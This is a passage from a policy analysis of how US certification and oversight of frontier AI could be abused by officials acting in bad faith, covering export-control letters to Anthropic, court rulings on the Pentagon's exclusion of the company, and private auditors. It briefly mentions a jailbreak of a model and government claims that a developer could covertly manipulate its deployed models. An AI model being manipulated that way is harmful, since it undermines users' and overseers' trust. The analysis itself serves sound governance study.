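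A Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) rule gave listed companies an explicit right to request removal, and the committee grants some requests. The committee must vote within 30 days of circulating a request, unless all its members agree to wait. If the company loses, it can't use the normal appeals procedure. A department that loses the vote can take the matter to the committees that handle licence disputes, and finally to the president.

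BIS also keeps a list of trusted foreign buyers, but the voting rules for it favour restriction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, admitting a buyer takes a unanimous vote and removing one takes a majority. This is reasonable if arming an adversary is much worse than losing a sale. The same design would be dangerous in AI certification, because a developer that had lost its certificate would need every department's vote to get it back, including that of the department it had quarrelled with.

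Voting rules also don't make a committee act. S&P Global (2026) reported in July, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. According to Legis1 (2026), critics in both parties blame the freeze on trade diplomacy with Beijing. Under an agreement reached at Busan, the United States had suspended for a year a rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

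A staff shortage could be a more innocent explanation, but Kessler's complaints of overwork were mainly about enforcement. Any member department can propose a listing and force a vote. Either none did so for nine months, or every proposal failed. The simplest explanation is that they were all following one policy.

### Letters that avoid the vote

BIS can also write privately to a single company to say it now needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect at once and need no public comment (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) describes them as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often followed by public restrictions. Used this way, a letter stops a suspicious shipment while officials write a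 rule.

The Entity List committee can vote to send such a letter, but BIS can also send one without asking the committee. Kessler told the House committee that for these letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. An official who expects to lose a vote can therefore avoid it by having BIS send a letter on its own.

Kessler confirmed that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had no interagency review, and said the law required none. He denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI later praised even the original safeguards.

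Officials elsewhere in the government took part informally. The National Security Agency looked at the jailbreak, and *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the problem with other senior officials that Friday morning. The discussion may have been serious, but nobody had to write down a recommendation or cite a legal basis for it, and no department had a right of appeal.

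A formal vote might well have gone the same way, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, according to Rozenshtein. Interagency review would probably have done more to document the decision than to prevent it.

Kessler's claim that the law required no review is open to question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter also cited section 4817 of the 2018 act, which covers emerging technology. That section, as published on FindLaw, allows Commerce to impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required", but only for technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment.

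Four members of the House had asked Lutnick in June whether he had followed that process, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. If nobody had identified the models that way, section 4817 did not authorise the letter, and Lutnick could rely only on the military-intelligence regulation. His letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

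A licence application from Anthropic would have brought the other departments back into the decision, because section 4817 applies Executive Order 12981 to applications for technology controlled under that section. Instead, the dispute ended in negotiation, and Lutnick lifted his restrictions.

Kessler now treats the letter as a standing threat. According to S&P Global, a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next AI company come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now understand it could use them on anyone who bypasses the testing scheme in Trump's June order. That scheme is voluntary, so he was threatening to penalise companies for opting out. He also defended the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward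 industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

### The Nvidia licences

The president can also settle a licensing question before the departments have reviewed it. In April 2025, Commerce told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China, and said he had first asked for 20 percent. That December, he announced that Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

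Officials argued that selling American chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology, and that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. An honest official could believe this, but it does not explain the payments, since taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to a military. The 2018 act also forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and the administration later recast the H200 payment as an import tariff on chips passing through the United States.

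State, Defense and Energy could still review individual H200 export applications, but the president had already publicly approved the sales. Because he also decides the final appeal, a department that objected would have been asking him to reverse his own decision.

According to Legis1, the government had approved about $10 billion in H200 licences by July 2026, but Kessler said very few of the chips had shipped. Washington's delays may explain part of the gap, though Beijing had also discouraged Chinese companies from buying. At the same hearing Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, criticised BIS guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep smuggled Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved bipartisan bills in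 April to close such loopholes.

Members also complained about delays in processing licences, according to Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). An official who wants to refuse a company without giving reasons can leave its application unanswered, and the delay will look the same as one caused by a heavy workload. The budget request Kessler was defending would add 370 positions for enforcement but only 38 for the unit that handles licences, so officials could still easily blame delays on a lack of staff.

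### What an exporter can still argue in court

Most federal agencies must invite public comment on new rules, and a judge can strike down their decisions if they are arbitrary. Judge Korman used that power against the FDA over Plan B. With narrow exceptions, the 2018 act exempts export control from both public comment and this kind of court review, so an exporter can't win just by showing that a decision was unreasonable or unexplained.

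The export exemption removes only the ordinary review provisions, so a developer could still bring constitutional claims, such as that officials had punished its speech or denied it due process. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the law shielded such dismissals from ordinary review, because Congress must be explicit if it wants to bar those claims.

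A company can also argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, but the standard is demanding. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, because Commerce had not clearly exceeded its authority.

The exemption makes a bad-faith certifier much harder to beat in court. A drug company can win by showing that the FDA's reasons were poor, but an AI developer facing an export order would have to prove an improper motive or an obvious lack of legal authority. The government also would not have to hand over the file that ordinary review requires.

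Even so, the June letter might not have held up in court. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that it would survive a challenge from Anthropic, which never sued over it. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that letting someone use a model over the internet does not export it. BIS had written in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Commerce would struggle to get around this. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not cover it.

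Legion Legaltech also argued that the models and their output are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from government restriction. Section 4817 of the export statute, which the letter cited, forbids Commerce to use that section against anything this part of sanctions law protects, although the essay describes the export regulations as lacking such a limit. A court that accepted the company's description of the models would have had a reason in the export statute to rule against the letter. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued.

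### Several departments, one president

Review by several departments has benefits. Defense knows more than Commerce about how an army might use a product, and Energy knows more about nuclear weapons. Requiring a written legal basis for each objection should also discourage frivolous ones. These benefits help most against honest mistakes, and the earlier calculation showed that extra approvers catch little else when one person controls them.

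Written dissent also has to reach someone outside the chain of command. Plan B's reviewers left signed opinions that a judge later compared with the official reasons. Executive Order 12981 does not require the departments to publish their recommendations, and judges don't see most of these recommendations because export licensing is exempt from ordinary judicial review. Congress could demand to see them, but a president's allies in Congress may not want to.

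Defenders of the present system would reply that elected government should work this way, because voters choose a president to run foreign policy and national security, and a department head who could defy the president would not answer to voters. Divided authority is also slow. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

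A process that can take 90 days is too slow to stop an attack that could start tonight, but that only justifies letting one official impose a short emergency hold. Anthropic's restrictions lasted eighteen days, and no other department's consent was needed at any point. After the first few days, urgency is a poor reason for leaving the other departments out.

The argument from legitimacy is harder to answer. How much risk to accept for the sake of trade with China is a political question, and a president should be able to overrule the Defense Department on it. But voters also elect Congress, which decides what officials may use export controls for, and it hasn't authorized using them to punish a critic. Because the president can dismiss department heads, they are accountable to voters on policy, but they are also poor guards against a president who abuses the system.

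For AI certification, Commerce, State, Defense and Energy should therefore count as a single approver on any case the president cares about, including any application from a developer that has publicly angered the White House. On routine applications, which the president never hears about, the agencies' disagreements are probably genuine and their separate reviews are worth having.

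## Can courts correct a bad-faith decision in time?

The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary but not a federal judge, who holds office for life, so courts are the closest thing the federal government has to an approver independent of the president. But a judge can act only after someone sues, usually defers to officials on technical questions, and may not rule until a frontier model has lost its lead over rivals. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on much the same evidence and reached opposite results.

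### What a judge may ask and see

A company that objects to an agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In Anthropic's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to be the product of expertise. The challenger has to persuade the judge, and the judge must uphold a decision that the evidence allowed even if she would have decided otherwise.

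Courts also presume that officials have acted properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. Judges normally look only at the administrative record, which the agency itself compiles. An official who keeps the real reason out of the record therefore has a large advantage in court.

A judge may consider evidence outside the agency's file after a strong showing of bad faith. This exception is partly circular, because an agency is likely to leave out the documents that would prove bad faith. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, used the exception to admit Emil Michael's email telling Anthropic that a deal was "very close", but only after finding signs of pretext in the file itself. Courts in that region usually allow outside evidence on constitutional claims, which helps challengers.

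The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Evidence showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court held that he could lawfully have added the question, but that his explanation was contrived. It sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, which could try again with a genuine reason but had no time left before the census forms had to be printed. In a dispute over an AI release, the time pressure would fall on the developer rather than the certifier.

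### Proving retaliation

A company can also win by showing that officials punished it for its speech, even if their stated reasons are good. It must prove that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the punishment would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then has to show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. Shifting the burden of proof matters because officials hold most of the evidence about what they would have done.

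Lin did not accept the Pentagon's claim that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The limits on Claude had been in force for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also weakened their own defence by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which implied that signing the contract would not have protected the company.

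The way officials prepared the decision also counted against them. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. Hegseth made the legally required statement that no milder measure would do, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one.

Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Judge Lin refused to apply that looser test because the government went beyond ending a contract and told private companies not to deal with Anthropic. A certifier is a regulator rather than a customer, so courts should also apply the stricter test when an AI developer challenges a certifier's decision.

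Lin's ruling depended heavily on how openly the officials had expressed their anger. Earlier in 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a federal employee union's retaliation claim over an executive order. The talking points issued with that order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and it rested on plausible security grounds. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into their orders. Officials who kept it out would have been harder to defeat in court.

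### One exclusion under two laws

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two statutes. One, from 2010, covers purchases for national security systems, and a company can challenge its use in an ordinary district court. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires every challenge to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, which it filed on March 9.

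On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks official action until the court decides the case. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the circuit court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply "during an active military conflict". MeriTalk reported that the two rulings together let Anthropic work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon.

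The government appealed Lin's injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension of it, and had little need for one while the other exclusion remained in force. According to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), the Pentagon reaffirmed that exclusion on June 3.

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25.

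| Question | District court in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the department tests each version first | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Why did the department exclude it? | To punish public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
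| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, because Anthropic had a chance to respond afterwards |
| How much deference? | Some, but there was no real basis for suspecting sabotage | "More deference" on national security |

### Where the two courts part

The definitions explain much of the difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive because its definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold technology creates an operational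 risk even without intending sabotage. That is a fair point, since a commander whose software does not carry out an order has the same problem whatever the supplier's motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside statutory terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not include a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, takes up this warning and calls the law a potentially coercive procurement tool.

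The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions stopped government users from doing a task. The California record contained one such episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also relied on a dispute about using Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform. In the California case, Lin interpreted that dispute as an employee asking a question, after which the chief executive confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

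The judges may have been asking different questions about motive. In its opinion's opening summary, the D.C. Circuit says the department did not exclude Anthropic over its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon's demands. Both could be right, since officials had long tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for regulation. Lin's question fits the evidence better, given the complaints about the press in Michael's memo.

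The majority treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless. It reasoned that Anthropic could not show an earlier hearing would have changed anything, because the department had sent its reasons on March 19, considered Anthropic's reply, and rejected it. This reasoning helps an official acting in bad faith, who will always reject the objections afterwards. A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held that a Chinese company was entitled to see the evidence and answer it before the Pentagon put it on a public list, unless the government showed a specific need for haste.

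The D.C. Circuit's ruling may prove more important for AI certification, because a safety law would naturally define risk by what a model can do. A model that helps people make a bioweapon is dangerous even if its developer means well. So a developer trying to prove bad faith would usually have to rely on the *official's* motives, and it would have very little to support its case if the judge were reluctant to examine those motives on security questions.

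### After the rulings

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had justified skipping advance notice with one sentence about urgency, and that the company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups get.

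The case was still open in mid-November, and the exclusion stands until the judges act. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

### Twenty-seven days, or two hundred and ten

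| Step in the Anthropic cases | Days after the February 27 directive |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sues in both courts | 10 |
| Lin issues the preliminary injunction | 27 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other exclusion | 40 |
| Lin gives final judgment | 181 |
| D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
| Anthropic asks for a rehearing | 228 |

Lin issued the injunction seventeen days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court. A 27-day block uses up about 15 percent of a model's six-month lead, and a block lasting until the final judgment would use up nearly all of it. ABC waited longer for temporary relief, winning its injunction 211 days after the FCC's early-renewal order.

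If Anthropic had sued over the eighteen-day June shutdown the morning after Lutnick's letter, and a judge had ruled as quickly as Lin did, the injunction would have come on June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic would also have had a weaker case, since export decisions are exempt from arbitrary-and-capricious review.

An order that short will usually expire before a court rules on it. Officials can also lift an order when they start to fear losing a lawsuit over it, and keep the power to issue another. Lin noted that courts can still hear such a case unless it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur, but a company that has its product back has less reason to keep paying lawyers.

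Winning also doesn't always end the restriction. When the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Chinese company in August, it found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because she had also found that it didn't meet the legal definition.

Most of the practical benefit therefore comes from temporary relief, and here the government has an advantage. In a 1986 case, Judge Richard Posner reduced the decision to a formula. A court should grant an injunction if

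$$P \times H_{\text{keep}} > (1-P) \times H_{\text{lift}}$$

Here P is the chance that the company will eventually win, H_keep is the harm of wrongly keeping the restriction until the case ends, and H_lift is the harm of wrongly lifting it. A judge who is 90 percent sure that a certifier has acted unlawfully should still refuse an injunction if wrongly lifting the restriction would do more than nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Officials supply most of the evidence about H_lift, so a dishonest official has an incentive to exaggerate it. The D.C. Circuit's April order weighed harms in a similar way.

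### Stopping the clock

An automatic stay would suspend a certifier's order as soon as the developer sued, without waiting for a judge. Similarly, broadcast licences stay in force while a renewal is under review. A closer model is the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. Under that law, a losing bidder's prompt complaint to the GAO normally suspends the federal contract until the GAO decides, which it must do within 100 days. The contracting agency can override the suspension if it finds that urgent and compelling circumstances will not allow a delay.

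When the danger is real, an automatic stay is the riskiest of the designs. Any developer would sue, including one whose model was helping people attack hospitals, and the model would remain on the market while the case was pending. If the developer published the weights in that time, the government could never undo it. An emergency override solves that problem but gives a dishonest certifier its power back, unless a judge can review the override within days. Automatic stays make more sense for slow measures, such as an unexplained demand that a developer reapply for a certificate it already holds.

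Fast-track courts would shorten the wait without deciding in advance who bears the risk. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case, over newspapers' publication of a secret history of the Vietnam War, fifteen days after the government first sued. But the D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's case and still took 200 days from filing to judgment, so a statute would need a deadline, perhaps thirty days for a ruling on temporary relief. It should also send every challenge to the same court. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under only one of the two laws involved, so the Pentagon could lose in California while its exclusion of Anthropic stood in Washington.

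A rushed judge may simply trust the government, though. That gives the right result if the danger is real, but it also lets a lying official get what he wants. A specialist court for AI would know the subject better, but it might hear only a few cases a year, and the president who appointed its judges might also control the certifier.

### Judges who can read the evidence

Federal judges can see classified evidence without a security clearance, but their staff and the developer's lawyers need one. A certification law could require the government to clear a few lawyers for each developer in advance, so that disputes would not begin with weeks of vetting. The law could also give judges neutral technical advisers, whom they can already appoint as expert witnesses.

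How much an adviser would have helped in 2026 depends on the dispute. The Pentagon case turned mainly on law and motive, and the D.C. Circuit did not rely on the idea that Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered. The main question in the June shutdown was how much an attacker could do with the flaw that Amazon's researchers had found. A cleared technical expert with Amazon's report and access to the model might have answered that in days.

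If the danger is real, each additional person who reads a working attack could leak it. Few people are qualified to advise a judge on such attacks, and many of them have worked for a developer or the government. A judge who relied on one of them in a closed hearing would let an unelected expert decide a question that neither side could properly argue. Each side should at least see the adviser's findings and be able to reply.

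### Making the government sue first

Under a court-first rule, officials would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would work this way. The burden of delay would fall on the government instead of the developer. Officials would also have to settle on a reason, with evidence, before they act. Lutnick's letter would have needed a sworn account of what the flaw allowed, and officials would have had to reduce the several explanations they gave the press to one.

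The nearest American precedent suggests that judges lean towards stopping a claimed danger, although opponents of such a rule worry that a judge would hesitate while people died. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had used unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren blocked it, writing that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. So court approval may be a weak barrier against an official who exaggerates, but it need not prevent urgent action.

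The objection about speed is stronger, since even a cooperative judge needs hours to read the papers. Surveillance law has a compromise for emergencies, in which the attorney general can authorise wiretapping at once but must apply to a court within seven days. A certifier could similarly impose a short hold at once, which would lapse unless the government filed in time and a judge extended it. Under a seven-day rule, Lutnick would have had to submit Amazon's report and the NSA's review to a judge by June 19, eleven days before he lifted the controls.

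A hostile official could still abuse the emergency hold by issuing one after another. A statute could limit this by allowing only one hold per model unless the government has new evidence. It would also have to treat pressure on the developer to withdraw a model "voluntarily" as a hold, or officials would go back to pressuring developers by phone.

### When nobody sues

All these designs help a developer whose model the government has blocked, but they do very little about a certifier who approves a friend's dangerous model. The friend will not sue, and most other people can't, because a federal court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the FDA's relaxed rules for the abortion drug mifepristone, because the doctors who brought it did not prescribe the drug and could not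 show that the rules harmed them. Someone who fears a future AI-assisted attack would find it at least as hard to show an injury. Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, which protects a certifier who ignores a friend's broken promises.

A court-first rule could make this worse, since an official could protect a friend by declining to file. Congress could let others bring the case, such as a state attorney general or a rival developer that had to meet the standard itself. Rivals have the motive and the expertise, as Mylan showed in the generic drug scandal. They would also sue to delay honest approvals, and a judge would have trouble telling those suits from valid ones at the start of a case.

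Fee awards could bring in challengers with less money. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, the government pays a winning party's legal costs unless its own position was "substantially justified", but the main provision excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees. Extending it to frontier developers would change little. Legal fees are small next to the losses at stake, since Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 alone from the Pentagon's measures, and the award would come from public funds rather than from the official responsible. Fee awards would help a small developer more, or a public-interest group contesting an approval. However, an honest certifier might hesitate to block a dangerous model for fear of a fee award, which is a good reason to keep the exception for substantially justified positions.

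Even a well-funded challenger would need to know that something was wrong with the model before suing. That would be hard to find out if the developer and the certifier both wanted to keep a bad test result quiet.

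## Can private auditors keep certification out of political hands?

When a developer and a certifier both want to hide a bad test result, a private auditor could testify about it in court. Several proposals would also give auditors most of the certifier's work. This would remove the easiest way to apply political pressure, because the president cannot dismiss an auditor's staff or order them to stop work. But the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor, and the government still decides who may act as one. Good field evidence suggests that lawmakers can fix much of the payment problem. The government's control over who may audit is harder to fix, and nobody seems to have tested a solution.

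### How the independent verification model works

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government decides what result it wants, for example that a model must not give novices real help with a biological weapon. It then licenses several private bodies, which design their own tests and compete to check whether developers achieve that result. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, proposed a related version that he calls private governance. A nonprofit, Fathom, turned it into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

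In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes an optional scheme. Developers that joined would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from injury lawsuits over what customers did with their models. The verifier would examine the whole company instead of approving each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly. A hostile official could then no longer delay a launch by holding up its approval, but the legal protection for everything the company sells would depend on one certificate.

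Ball described further benefits in *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The government could buy only from certified companies, and insurers and large corporate customers would probably avoid the others. Losing a certificate could therefore be very costly even if no law required one. Ball has ties to Fathom and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, though he presented the proposal as his own.

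Ball's case for private bodies is mostly practical. They can pay technical experts far more than an agency can and buy computing power faster, and foreign regulators may trust them more than they trust an arm of the US government. The treatment of CAISI adds a political reason, because officials could not fire a private firm's head or order its staff to stop work. Ball writes that senior officials fired CAISI's new head within days, and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos.

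Ball concedes that the verifiers would at first mostly check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that the leading developers are best placed to try. This approach does little to stop a careless developer, which can write itself an easy plan. But it does limit a hostile official, who can't make the standard stricter for a developer that criticizes them if that developer wrote it.

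### Who has power over the auditor

| Power | Who usually has it | What a developer could do | What a bad-faith government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | The developer | Hire the most lenient auditor | Hint at which auditor would satisfy it |
| Paying | The developer | Give no more work to a strict auditor | Threaten the auditor's other income, such as federal contracts |
| Licensing | The government | Lobby for friendly auditors | License only loyal auditors, or none |
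| Dismissing | Both | End the contract before a bad report | Withdraw the licence after an unwelcome finding |

Power over auditors' licences gives an official a less precise way to punish a critic than direct control of certificates. An official who withdraws an auditor's licence to hurt one critic also hurts the auditor's other clients, which may include the official's friends. This would be more visible and create more opponents than denying the critic a certificate. The protection disappears if each auditor has only one large client, which could easily happen with so few frontier developers.

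A government can also pressure private professionals even if it has no power over their licenses. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms because of their clients and the lawyers they had employed. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances and their clients' federal contracts. Four firms sued and won in the district courts, but nine others made deals with the White House, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. A small auditing firm would have less money for a legal fight than any of these firms.

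Security clearances would give officials leverage over auditors. Trump's June order calls for a classified benchmark, so an auditor would need cleared staff to use it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch. An official could therefore stop an auditor from running the most important tests by denying its staff clearances, without revoking its licence.

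If an official keeps the final decision, even an honest and well-protected auditor cannot prevent a wrongful refusal, but it can make one harder to defend. In June, a licensed auditor could have measured how much Amazon's bypass unlocked in Fable. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have sent his letter, but Congress and the courts would have had a signed assessment to compare with his reasons, as Judge Korman had in the Plan B case.

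### What happened when plants stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, much as AI developers would under most IVO proposals.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four changes:

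- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to the plants and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing the numbers.

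Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the false reports came mainly from the arrangement rather than the auditors' character.

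The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because the plants received all of them together. A legislature that copied only the central fee pool might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment, in 2015.

Two differences limit the lesson for AI. First, an engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney again a few days later. A second team can rerun an AI benchmark, but cannot so easily check an auditor's judgement that the benchmark covered the right dangers. Second, and more important for bad faith, the regulator in Gujarat agreed to the experiment, and the researchers controlled how auditors were assigned and paid. The result therefore shows how to stop auditors from serving the companies they audit, but not how to stop them from serving a dishonest regulator.

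### The PIP breast implants

The European Union's system for medical devices is a large-scale precedent for licensed private certifiers. National governments designate companies called notified bodies to check manufacturers' products and quality systems before sale. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) commissioned the German company TÜV Rheinland to do these checks (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

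PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before regulators pulled them from the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). TÜV Rheinland had visited the company eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, but did not test the implants or look at the company's business records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud.

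Courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was at fault. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, but had to investigate when evidence suggested that a device broke the rules, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. France's highest court then threw out a ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland of negligence, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). In 2021 a Paris appeals court found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out in the company's defence that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

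Nobody proved that TÜV Rheinland knew about PIP's industrial silicone or that its fee made it careless. But a certifier that announces its visits and asks for few documents is cheap and pleasant to hire, and a rival that demanded more might have struggled to win PIP's business. The EU later made unannounced visits compulsory.

### What AI auditors can see

AI developers also have a lot of control over what their auditors see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers do share more, they usually do so under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published, so outsiders may never learn that a bad finding was softened or withheld.

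The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much to trust an audit. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including Brundage's institute, AVERI, so they could gain from more auditing.

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on what the company provides | Proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
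| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the whole company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
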